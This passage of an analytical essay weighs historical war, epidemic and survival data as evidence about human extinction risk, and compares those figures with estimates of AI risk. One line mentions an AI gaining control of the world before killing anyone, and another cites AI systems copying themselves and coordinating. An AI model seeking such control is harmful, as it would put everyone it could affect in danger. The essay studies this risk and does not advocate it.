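| 9 × 10^-12 | Grilo's fit to the 32 worst years | Almost 100% | 1 in a billion |

Humanity's survival over six centuries is strong evidence against an annual extinction risk above about 0.5%. It barely helps distinguish a risk of 0.02% from zero, because both make survival likely. This inference also assumes that the risk was constant, but nobody in 1400 had the weapons to kill everyone. A selection effect may weaken the inference further, since only survivors can make it.

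### The 32 worst years

Because these estimates varied so widely, Grilo put most weight on a different method. He fitted ordinary power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years, reasoning that the most extreme years are the most informative about extinction. Using the worst 48% of years, he got about the same risk as Clare. Using only years in which conflict killed at least 0.1% of humanity, he got about 0.001% a year. Using the 32 worst years, he got 8.98 × 10^-12, and he considered 32 points enough to rely on.

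That last figure implies a tail index of about 4.4, which makes a year ten times as deadly about 25,000 times rarer. This index is far above Braumoeller's 0.5, but it depends on an unusual sample. Grilo's worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. That war lasted 31 years, so it may supply most of the 32 points. If it does, the steep slope mainly reflects how much one war's death rate varied from year to year, which is no guide to how much worse the next war could be.

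The correction for missing records also makes those years rank as the worst. It multiplies the recorded deaths for 1630 by nearly 12, even though this was a European war and the catalogue's gaps are largest outside Europe. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars. Taken literally, the corrected figures for the 30 worst years add up to at least 18% of humanity, a higher share than most careful estimates give for the Black Death.

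Grilo argued more broadly that the tail must bend downwards somewhere, because deaths cannot exceed the population. Clauset replied that chance distorts the far end of a tail most, so data drawn from a true power law will often appear to bend there, and a curve that follows the bend is overfitting. Grilo accepted this but thought the bend was still some evidence, and that noisy data should make us rely more on our prior knowledge that deaths have a limit.

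Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but that limit cannot explain the bend Grilo found at about 0.1% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb convert losses to a scale with no upper limit, on which a loss of 1% becomes 1.005% and a loss of 10% becomes 10.5%. The limit therefore barely affects the curve until losses are far larger than any in the dataset. If the tail really does steepen at 0.1%, the cause must be something else, such as exhausted armies, peace settlements or the difficulty of fighting everywhere at once. That cause might not restrain a different kind of war.

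For other hazards, a power law sometimes holds for the largest recorded events and sometimes doesn't. Corral and González compared many geophysical datasets and found that earthquakes in California and meteor fireballs follow a power law as far as the data go. Rainfall and tropical cyclones follow one only up to a point and then fall off faster, and log-normal curves describe wildfires and sinkholes better. Often the physical reason is obvious, since a river valley can hold only so much water. But a faster falloff can be seen only in data that include large enough events, and no data on human deaths include an event that killed anywhere near 100% of humanity.

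### Years or wars?

Clare would have preferred Grilo to count deaths per war, as most conflict researchers do. Grilo counted them per year because a long war could kill 8 billion people over a century without ending the species, if enough children were born in the meantime. The world's population grew during both world wars.

He is right that a total of 8 billion deaths is not the same as extinction. But the years of a war are not independent of one another. A terrible 1943 made a terrible 1944 much more likely, so treating them as separate draws overstates the amount of evidence. Grilo replied that the choice makes little difference, since his power law for years gave 0.0122% and Clare's for wars gave 0.0124%. The match is partly a coincidence, because Clare's figure includes his guesses about how much safer the world has become. Without them, it would be 0.03% a year. Still, a factor of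 two or three is tiny compared with the gap between a power law and a curve that gives zero.

### Averaging curves that disagree

When models differ by ten orders of magnitude, how we combine them affects the estimate more than any single fit does. For the 100 best curves in Grilo's 2023 post, the median annual probability of extinction was 6.36 × 10^-14, but the mean was 0.132%, or about 12% a century.

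Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments that something close to the mean is correct. Suppose there are ten possible models of the tail, each with a 10% chance of being right, and the data barely favour one over another. By the rules of probability, the overall probability of extinction is then the average of the ten models' probabilities. If one model gives 1% and the other nine give zero, the average is 0.1%. The median is zero, which ignores the only model that gives extinction any probability.

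Grilo answered that low estimates barely affect a mean. If seven forecasters give 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to one in ten million, the mean is 1.59%, and it would hardly change if the lowest four had said zero. He preferred the median, which had done better than the mean at combining forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. Grilo consulted Jaime Sevilla, who has written about combining forecasts, but Sevilla sided with Greenblatt. In his view, the mean shows that a fat tail dominates our uncertainty, and the priority is to rule that tail out.

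Greenblatt's argument is stronger, though the simple mean is too high. A median suits Metaculus forecasters, who have overlapping information, because it protects against the odd careless one. The curves are rival descriptions of the world, at most one of which is true, so they should be averaged with weights that depend on the evidence. Survival since 1400 all but eliminates any curve that puts the risk of extinction above 1% a year. Five of Grilo's well-fitting curves did, and they probably account for much of his mean. But survival cannot eliminate a power law like Clare's. Someone who gives that power law a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, should estimate the risk at 0.12% a century. To reach 6.36 × 10^-14 a year, they would have to give it a chance of about one in two billion. None of the fits justifies that much confidence that the power law is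 wrong, and Grilo said that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Grilo's best counterargument is that a power law gives an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year only if a war that kills 10% of humanity in a year has at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone, which he thought far too high. Clare thought it high "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and allowed that his own estimate might be ten times too large. The tournament's superforecasters would presumably agree with Grilo, since their figures for nuclear war imply a chance of about 2%. When Grilo used a curve that puts the chance at 1.44%, he got a yearly extinction risk of 3.4 × 10^-7, or 0.003% a century, which is low but still far above his preferred figure.

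Greenblatt also suggested trying the method on asteroids. Extrapolating from two hundred years of deaths from asteroid impacts would give a vanishingly small probability of an impact that kills a billion people, regardless of what astronomers know about the objects in the sky. Grilo replied that the worst year in his war data would need about 300 times as many deaths to reach extinction, while the worst year for asteroids would need at least ten million times as many. The distinction is fair, but the two cases differ only in degree.

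### A curve that respects the limit

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to war deaths on their unlimited scale, which rules out deaths beyond the world population without forcing the tail to end early. Their shape parameter is 1.59, equivalent to a tail index of 0.63. When they resampled their data 100,000 times, the index exceeded 1 in fewer than 0.5% of the resampled sets. They gave no probability of extinction, but some related probabilities can be calculated from their published numbers.

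Conflicts that killed a share of the population equivalent to at least 500,000 people today have occurred about once every 9.6 years. Combining that rate with their curve gives a war that kills at least 10% of humanity about once every 800 years. A war that leaves 5,000 or fewer people alive has a probability of about 0.006% a year, or 0.6% a century.

This estimate has the opposite fault to Grilo's, which rests on a few extreme years. The index of 0.63 describes hundreds of conflicts, about half of which killed 0.01% of humanity or less. Extrapolating from them to a war that kills 99.9999% assumes that one mechanism governs the whole range, and that halving the population from 10,000 to 5,000 is no harder than halving it from 8 billion to 4 billion.

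Clauset's research supports a similar figure, but only if a guess is added. In 2018 he estimated a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths in the next 1,339 years, or about 0.05% a year. In a 2023 post, Grilo notes that someone might then assume a 10% chance that such a war ends in extinction, which gives 0.005% a year, or 0.5% a century. Grilo distrusts such guesses because people tend to pick numbers between 1% and 99% for anything they don't understand. Clauset told Grilo that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science", and that nobody should believe they are accurate in the extreme tail.

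### Epidemics

Disease data suggest a heavier tail than Grilo found for war. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. It stops at 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later outbreaks. The paper calculates each epidemic's intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of world population, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the results, with a tail index of 0.71.

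The 1918 influenza was the most intense epidemic in Marani and colleagues' data, killing 0.57% of humanity a year. If new epidemics keep appearing at the rate they did between 2000 and 2019, they expect one at least that intense about every 400 years. Extending their curve to 100% a year, an intensity 175 times higher, makes the expected wait 40 times longer. That is about 16,000 years, or a probability of about 0.6% a century. In a conference abstract on the same work, Marani and colleagues gave a similar figure: if a vaccine takes a year to develop, a pandemic that kills most of humanity should recur in less than 12,000 years on average. They also warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would make all these events about three times as frequent.

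Intensity, however, measures how fast a disease kills, not the total share of people it kills. A disease that killed at a rate of 100% a year but burned out in a month would kill about 8% of people. The team chose intensity partly because it has no upper limit, which makes the curve easier to fit, but intensity leaves out how long an epidemic can keep killing, and extinction depends on that. Killing most of humanity would also fall short of extinction, since 60% dead would leave more than 3 billion people alive.

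Grilo's *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, also from 2024, applied his method for wars to these epidemics, with the record extended back to 1500. The results varied widely depending on which years he fitted. Fits to moderately bad years gave an extinction probability of 0.02% to 0.08% a year, or 2% to 8% a century, while a fit to only the two worst years gave 10^-34. He thought two points were far too few to rely on, and concluded that, based on past data, a pandemic could possibly cause extinction.

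The higher figures are probably an artefact. Grilo had no estimate of how many epidemic deaths are missing from the records, so he borrowed Brecke's guess for wars, which multiplies deaths in the early sixteenth century by about 15. The corrected figures imply that epidemics killed 20% of humanity in 1519 and 1520, and another 29% between 1545 and 1548. Each would exceed most careful estimates of the Black Death, and Steinhardt puts the Mexican epidemic of 1545–1548 below 2%. A commenter added that these deaths came largely from Old World diseases reaching people in the Americas who had never been exposed to them, which cannot happen again in the same way. Another commenter found that a power law with a cut-off fitted the same dataset well and implied that extreme pandemics are much less likely. Grilo did not believe his own curve either, and guessed that the chance of extinction from a natural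 pandemic was below 10^-10 a year.

### The range, and what it means for AI

The table gives the main extrapolations in comparable terms. Several of the probabilities follow from published fits that their creators did not extrapolate this far.

| Extrapolation | Outcome | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, 1/r line extended | Extinction, all causes | 2% |
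| The same, with a tail index of 2 | Extinction, all causes | 0.02% |
| Clare's estimate for war | Extinction | 1.2% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's fit for war | 5,000 survivors or fewer | 0.6% |
| *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, 32 worst years | Extinction | 1 in a billion |
| Marani and colleagues on epidemics | Most of humanity dead | More than 0.8% |

Defensible fits therefore give a probability of extinction between practically zero and a percent or two per century. The highest estimates come from simple power laws, which probably overstate the chance of killing the last survivors. Curves that fall off sharply for the largest events give the lowest estimates, but the evidence for that shape is very few events. About 0.1% per century is a reasonable middle figure for anyone who gives weight to both kinds of curve, though it depends more on judgement about which curves to trust than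 on the death tolls.

All of these figures are far below 10%. If an AI catastrophe is another draw from the same distribution as plagues, famines and wars, the record does not support a double-digit probability, even on the most pessimistic defensible fit. Hubinger's figure is more than 10% within a decade, while Steinhardt's extended line gives 0.2% per decade for all causes together. Moving from 0.2% to 10% takes evidence about 55 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. Starting from Grilo's fit to the 32 worst years, that factor would have to be more than a billion. A sceptic can use either curve to call 10% unsupported, but would need Grilo's, the weaker fit, to call it absurd.

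These extrapolations don't apply if AI belongs to a different class from past causes of mass death. Steinhardt, whose extrapolation gives the highest of these estimates for extinction, used the historical base rate to put the chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of people in the next 25 years at 5%. He expected AI to add another 10 percentage points because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and coordinate, as the causes of past catastrophes did.

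## Does the record look mild only because we survived to read it?

Every catastrophe behind these extrapolations left people to record it. An extinction would have left nobody, so no species can find one in its own past, however likely it was. Critics conclude that the lack of extinctions in human history is poor evidence that extinction is improbable. Relying on it would be survivorship bias, like judging the danger of motor racing by surveying retired drivers, none of whom died in a race. If the critics are right, the sceptics' starting probability could be far too low.

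### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put this objection into a formula. Take a single possible disaster in the past, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the probability that it happened, before we consider that anyone is here to ask. Let Q be the probability that humanity would survive it. If the eruption didn't happen, the model assumes that people are certain to exist today, and if it did, they exist with probability Q. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the eruption happened, given that people exist, is

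PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1/11. Half of all planets like this one would have had the eruption, but only one in eleven of those that still have people would find traces of it. Ćirković and colleagues divide 1/2 by 1/11 to get 5.5, and conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate from their past. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for a disaster that would certainly kill everyone.

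The anthropic shadow is the range of disasters so large and so recent that nobody could find them in their own past. For example, if an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years, no geologist would be alive to discover it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an earlier version of the argument, points out that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow even though we can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday.

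The shadow is supposed to affect only hazards whose frequency we estimate mainly from the Earth's history. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, and that count doesn't depend on whether an asteroid ever wiped out our ancestors. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mostly about natural hazards, and thought we could generally learn little about human-made ones from deep history.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

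In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the record needs no correction for survivorship. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate implies. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

We can see this by extending the eruption example to 11 periods of history. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and every eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. A geologist finds traces of exactly one eruption.

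| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survives | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. From that row alone, the geologist would conclude that eruptions are much more common than they appear. But life would hardly ever have lasted 11 periods if the chance were 1/2, and this outweighs the effect in the middle row. The final odds are 72 to 1, the same as if eruptions had never threatened anyone.

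Part of the anthropic shadow argument's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches no small fish, so someone using it can't infer from the catch how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that the analogy works only because the size of the holes doesn't depend on the fish, whereas the length of time humanity has survived does depend on how dangerous the world is.

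A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that we can't treat our survival as evidence, because we could never have observed the alternative. Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. Jill can plainly use the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. He also knows that he is Jack, but that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he can draw the same conclusion as Jill.

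Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar case with two guns, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If you learned nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to keep the same gun for a second round rather than switch. But people who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had defended the view that survivors learn nothing, largely gave it up after considering this argument.

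Crisford could rescue the shadow only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who have reached the same stage of history as us. The second assumption is arbitrary, and it's hard to say what "the same stage" would mean for another species. In the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden showed that a less unusual assumption leaves a small effect. In his example with two planets, survivors who initially thought it 50% likely that their world was dangerous should lower that to 38.5% under this assumption, or to 35.7% under a rival one. Both are large steps towards believing that the world is safe, and Finnveden doubted that there is any significant shadow.

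The disagreement isn't fully settled, because philosophers still dispute how people should reason about their own existence. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and worries that it hides an overdue natural catastrophe that a small human action could trigger. But he thinks that in most plausible cases the effect shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which leaves millions of years. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the problem isn't special to observers and that ordinary methods for handling selection are enough. Thomas and Crisford have the stronger argument. Survivors may count their survival as evidence, although it can be weak evidence if they haven't survived for long.

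### How survival limits the risk

If the yearly probability of extinction is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which equals 5% when pn is about 3. Any yearly risk above 3/n would therefore have given humanity less than a 5% chance of lasting this long, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper limit.

| Years without extinction | Since | Upper limit per year | Upper limit per century |
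|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | The first nuclear weapons | 1 in 27 | 98% |
| 2,000 | The time of the Roman Empire | 1 in 670 | 14% |
| 200,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 67,000 | 0.15% |
| 2 million | The first members of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 670,000 | 0.015% |

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival rule out a 10% chance of extinction per century if the risk was roughly constant, though 2,000 years would not be enough to do so. The longer period rules out even the 2% per century that comes from extending Steinhardt's 1/r line. At 0.02% a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion. The line therefore can't describe a risk that people have faced since prehistory, but it could still describe one that arose recently. Great wars and fast-moving plagues need large, connected populations, which didn't exist for most of those 200,000 years.

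A longer period gives a tighter limit but includes ancestors who lived very differently from us, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* gives limits for several starting points. Starting from the first members of *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens* lowers its most conservative limit from 1 in 14,000 a year to 1 in 140,000.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall also checked whether the anthropic shadow could have distorted their result. A species can date its own fossils only once it has something like science, which may take a long time to develop. If that always takes about 200,000 years, every species that dates its fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, however high its risk of extinction. They therefore modelled the time needed to develop science in four ways: as a single chance step, a step that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, and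 a fixed delay.

If there is only one lucky step, the correction is small, however slow that step usually is. The bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to about 1 in 12,000, and the less certain bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 53,000. The correction is small because a species that faced a very high risk and still reached science would nearly always have reached it quickly. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few survivors would usually look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

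The fixed delay has a much larger effect. If science can't arrive before 200,000 years have passed, then on their method we can't learn anything about the risk from a history of that length. The versions with a rising chance or many steps have nearly the same effect if they make early science almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because modern behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. It became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago.

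Thomas thinks they didn't need to worry even about the fixed delay. They assume that humans survived long enough to develop science, and then work out what the rest of the evidence adds. But surviving that long is the main evidence that the risk was low. When Thomas includes it in the calculation, he gets the original bounds unchanged.

Thomas makes the same criticism of *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005). The paper estimates the rate of disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. It uses the date of the Earth's formation to avoid relying on the Earth's survival. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so the Earth's late formation suggests that the disasters are rare. At the 95% level, this implies an average gap of at least 2.5 billion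 years between them. Thomas counts survival directly and gets at least 4.5 billion years, so the choice of method changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

Other species provide a further check, because most of them could have died out and people would still be here to study the question. Fossil records suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.8 in a million, well within the bounds for humans. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time of the Toba eruption. If the eruption had been so severe that humans survived only by luck, more of those species should show a crash.

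### Why the bound leaves out human-made risks

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues contrast these with newer risks, such as nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of that war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was over four times the paper's firmest bound on natural risk.

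For newer dangers, n is the number of years the danger has existed, and surviving a short time is weak evidence that the risk is low, even without an anthropic shadow. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, gives the example of someone in 1962 who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for 62 years is then 0.99^62, or 54%. At a risk of 0.1% a year it is 94%, so 62 years without nuclear war is less than twice as likely at the lower risk. For an AI capable of killing everyone, n is close to zero, and the rule gives no useful limit on the risk.

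### Disasters that survival can't hide

The sceptics' argument rests on the sizes of the catastrophes that people survived as well as on the absence of extinctions, and the shadow barely affects the record of those sizes. A plague that killed 60% of the 450 million people alive in 1346 would have left 180 million survivors, some of whom would have written about it. If Q is 0.99 and P is 1/2, the ratio that Ćirković and colleagues calculate is 1.005 instead of 5.5. Yet nobody has found an event in the last 2,000 years that killed even 40% of humanity.

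This is a fair reply to the critics, but the absence of events that killed between 50% and 100% of humanity is weaker evidence than it seems. On Steinhardt's extended line, events that kill at least a share r of humanity happen at a rate of 0.0002/r a year. The rate is 0.0004 a year for a share of 50% and 0.0002 for 100%, so events in that range should happen 0.0002 times a year, or 0.4 times in 2,000 years. The chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Someone who had thought this line and a world without such events equally likely should now favour the second by only 60 to 40.

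The evidence becomes stronger if we include smaller events. The Black Death probably killed no more than about 17% of humanity, and probably no other event in the period killed a larger share. The line predicts about two events between 17% and 100% in 2,000 years, which gives a 14% chance of seeing none. If the curve were steeper, with a tail index of 2 instead of 1 but the same rate of events killing at least 1%, that chance would be 87%. The absence of such events therefore favours the steeper curve by about six to one. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because I chose the 17% threshold after seeing where the recorded events stop.

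Critics of the shadow can also use partial disasters to limit the extinction rate without relying on human survival. If death tolls follow a power law with tail index a, there are 2^a − 1 events that kill between half and all of humanity for each one that kills everyone. That is one event if a is 1 and three if a is 2. If extinction-level disasters had been common and we had been lucky, disasters that killed more than half of humanity should have been at least about as common, and people would have recorded them. Seeing none in 2,000 years limits their rate to 1 in 670 a year, and with a tail index of 1 the same limit applies to extinctions.

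The absence of intermediate disasters is no evidence against a cause that would kill either almost nobody or everybody. Vacuum decay is the clearest example, because it would have no smaller version that people could survive. Critics who expect an AI to gain control of the world before killing anyone have a similar pattern in mind.

### Gaps in the written record

Historical records are also incomplete for ordinary reasons. Documents rot, chroniclers ignored distant places, and peoples that died out usually left no account of their end. But the loss of an entire people could still be small on a world scale. If a society of one million had died out in 1346, about 0.2% of humanity would have died. An event that killed half of humanity that year would have killed nearly as many people as lived in Asia, and historians could hardly have missed it.

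Small disasters are easier to miss than large ones, so gaps in the record can make the estimated risk of extinction too high. Suppose historians have found every event that killed at least 10% of humanity, but only half of those that killed at least 1%. The true rates would be 0.002 a year for the larger events and 0.04 a year for the smaller ones, so frequency would fall by a factor of 20 between the two sizes, instead of 10. Extending that steeper trend to 100% gives an extinction risk of 0.01% a year, half the original estimate. If historians have missed half of the events of every size, the estimate is 0.04% a year, double the original.

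Even enormous disasters may be unknown to us if they happened before writing. A plague that killed half of all humans 50,000 years ago might have left no trace that archaeologists or geneticists could recognise. The last two thousand years are only 1% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, and for most of the rest we don't know how close humanity came to dying out.

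## Have whole populations been almost wiped out?

Several small populations have lost nearly everyone within the last few centuries. In November 1918, a supply ship carried influenza to Okak, an Inuit settlement in Labrador, and 204 of its 263 residents (78%) died within about two months. Those who died were only one in nine million of the people then alive.

People who fear AI can cite populations that were almost wiped out against the sceptics' argument. The sceptics divide each death toll by the population of the whole world, most of whom were never in danger. An advanced AI would be new to everybody at once. On this view, the right precedents are populations that met something new and couldn't get away from it, and some of those lost 80% or more of their people.

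### What to divide by

The share of humanity that an event kills is the product of two factors:

share of humanity killed = share exposed × share of the exposed who die

A Mexican epidemic of 1545–1548, known by its Nahuatl name, cocoliztli, may have killed most of Mexico's population but only a small share of humanity. Steinhardt puts its death toll at 9 million, or 1.7% of humanity. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, put its mortality in Mexico at 80%. If both figures are right, the epidemic reached about 11 million people, or 2.2% of the world.

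Dividing deaths by world population makes sense for estimating how often humanity suffers a loss of a given size, because most disasters stay within one region. It makes less sense for a threat that would reach everyone, because then only the share of exposed people who die matters. Someone who applies the global figures to AI is assuming that an AI catastrophe would also miss most of the world.

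### The worst cases

The table lists eight populations that suffered heavy losses after outsiders arrived. Many of the starting figures are rough.

| Population | Years | Before | After | Share lost | Main causes | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 1492–1600 | 60.5 million | 6 million | 90% | Epidemics, war, enslavement, hunger | Estimates for 1492 run from about 8 million to 112 million |
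| Hispaniola | 1492–1508 | Perhaps 400,000 | 60,000 | 85% | Forced labour, war, hunger, disease | Estimates for 1492 run from tens of thousands to 8 million |
| Central Mexico | 1519–1568 | 20 million | 2.7 million | 87% | Smallpox, cocoliztli, war, forced labour | Estimates for 1519 run from 2 million to 52 million |
| Hawaii | 1778–1890 | Perhaps 300,000 | 41,000 | 86% | New diseases, low birth rates, emigration | Estimates for 1778 run from 100,000 to over 800,000 |
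| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 1803–1847 | Perhaps 6,000 | 47 | 99% | War with settlers, disease, removal | The 47 lived in a government settlement; others lived elsewhere |
| Moriori of the Chatham Islands | 1835–1862 | 1,660 | 101 | 94% | Invasion, enslavement, disease | How many deaths each cause explains |
| Okak | 1918 | 263 | 59 | 78% | Influenza | Counts differ by a few people |
| Western Samoa | 1918 | 38,000 | 29,500 | 22% | Influenza | The death toll is approximate |

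Some of the best figures are for the smallest populations. Two Māori groups invaded the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, in 1835. Moriori elders later wrote down the names of the people who had been alive at the time, so historians don't have to guess the starting population as they do for the Americas.

These are some of the worst cases on record, so they are not a fair sample. Koch and colleagues also list populations that met an unfamiliar disease and lost a far smaller share of their people. Smallpox killed about 30% of people in Japan in 735, and an epidemic in Athens in 430 BC killed about 25%. The table therefore shows what can happen to a population that meets something new, but not how often losses that large occur.

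### How many people lived in the Americas?

Nobody took a census of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Historians estimate the population from tribute records, the reported sizes of armies, the number of houses in abandoned settlements and the amount of food the land could have produced. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) reports that the estimates differ by up to a factor of 20.

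Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination. The typical total was 60.5 million, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 million and 78.2 million. They gave every estimate equal weight, whatever its quality, so the range shows how much scholars disagree. If the high estimates share a mistake, the typical total is too high.

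They had much less data for 1600, with only seven regional figures for the years after the epidemics, so they used the median of five estimates for the whole hemisphere, which was 6 million. Against that figure, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's low estimate for 1492 implies a loss of 29%, while the highest estimate, by Henry Dobyns, implies 94%.

The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci is more cautious than Koch and colleagues. In *La catastrofe non era un destino* (2005), he suggests that perhaps 30 or 40 million people lived in the Americas at contact and fewer than 10 million in the early 1600s, a loss of at least two-thirds to three-quarters. In an earlier article (2003), he discusses the much lower estimates of Ángel Rosenblat, who thought that 13 million people lived there in 1492 and that the number had fallen by only 2.5 million, or 19%, by 1570.

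The lowest estimates are probably too low. Several of them use the first colonial censuses to estimate the population before contact, but epidemics had already struck by then. Dobyns's estimates are probably too high, because he applied the rate of loss in well-documented places to much larger areas. A loss of more than half is therefore likely, and 90% is a reasonable estimate, though not a measured figure.

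Estimates of the starting population also have to fit the death rates. Koch and colleagues report that smallpox killed 30–50% of Mexico's people in 1520. If central Mexico had 20 million people, and smallpox killed 40% of them and cocoliztli then killed 80% of the survivors, about 2.4 million would have remained, close to the 2.7 million estimated for 1568. If it had only 5 million, 600,000 would have remained, so anyone who accepts a low starting population has to reject the 80% figure for cocoliztli. The fit at 20 million is weaker support than it looks, because the historian Sherburne Cook helped produce both the 80% figure and one of the high population estimates.

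### What ancient DNA adds

The argument over the Caribbean changed when geneticists began studying people who lived there before Columbus. Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, sequenced DNA from 174 ancient individuals, most of them from the islands. In a small population, two people picked at random are likely to share a recent ancestor, and therefore long identical stretches of DNA. The team counted these stretches on the X chromosomes of pairs of men from Hispaniola and Puerto Rico, and estimated that the two islands together had an effective population of about 3,100 (range 1,530 to 8,150).

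The number of people alive is usually three to ten times the effective population, which gives roughly 9,000 to 31,000 people, or about 82,000 at most. The Florida Museum's range is 10,000 to 50,000. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported 4 million on Hispaniola alone, but most modern historians have preferred a few hundred thousand.

But the genetic estimate is hard to reconcile with the first census of Hispaniola, which found 60,000 Indigenous people in 1508, after 16 years of war, forced labour and disease. If the census was roughly right, even 50,000 people on both islands in 1492 is too few. The DNA reflects about twenty generations of ancestors, so it could miss rapid growth shortly before Columbus arrived. Alternatively, the census may have been inaccurate, or the islands may have had an unusually large number of people for their effective population.

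This dispute matters a lot for the number of deaths but less for the share of the population lost by mid-century. In the 1540s, the Spanish chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that 500 of Hispaniola's original people and their unmixed descendants were left. A fall to 500 would be a loss of 99% from a starting population of 50,000 and 99.9% from 500,000.

But Oviedo's figure leaves out people of mixed descent. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that present-day Puerto Ricans have about 14% Indigenous ancestry, Dominicans 6% and Cubans 4%. The New York Times (2020) reported that millions of living people are descended from the islanders whom textbooks once called extinct.

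### Why so many people died

The best-known explanation is that Indigenous Americans had never been exposed to Old World diseases. In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby used the term "virgin soil epidemic" for an outbreak of a disease among people with no previous exposure to it. If new germs alone killed 90% of a population, the Americas would be a worrying precedent for anything new and dangerous, including an engineered pathogen.

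In *Virgin Soils Revisited*, Jones (2003) argues that later writers turned Crosby's idea into the much cruder claim that Indigenous Americans had "no immunity". All human populations can fight off unfamiliar infections; isolated peoples in the Amazon, for example, responded normally to measles and several vaccines. Jones also doubts that Europeans had evolved much special resistance, since smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century.

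A lack of childhood exposure probably did matter, because it left adults and children vulnerable at the same time. But this can happen to Europeans too. When smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 18,000 of about 50,000 people (36%) in one year by Jones's figures, though Koch and colleagues give 20–25%.

The strongest evidence for Jones's view is how much losses varied between places that faced the same diseases. The Huamanga region of Peru lost only 20% of its people between 1532 and 1570, thanks to a high birth rate, remote mountain settlements, clever politics and luck. Among the Maya, people living under heavy Spanish control at Lamanai died at higher rates than those in more isolated Tipu. When smallpox reached the Mandan of the northern Plains in 1837, months of famine had already weakened them, and cold, wet weather had kept them indoors in crowded lodges.

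Colonisers caused much of this hardship. They seized land and labour, and their livestock ate or trampled crops. Sick people couldn't plant or hunt, so they were hungrier when the next disease arrived. Jones thinks it may never be possible to measure how much immunity contributed, but argues that the epidemics may have had the same causes as epidemics everywhere else, such as poverty, social stress and a harsh environment.

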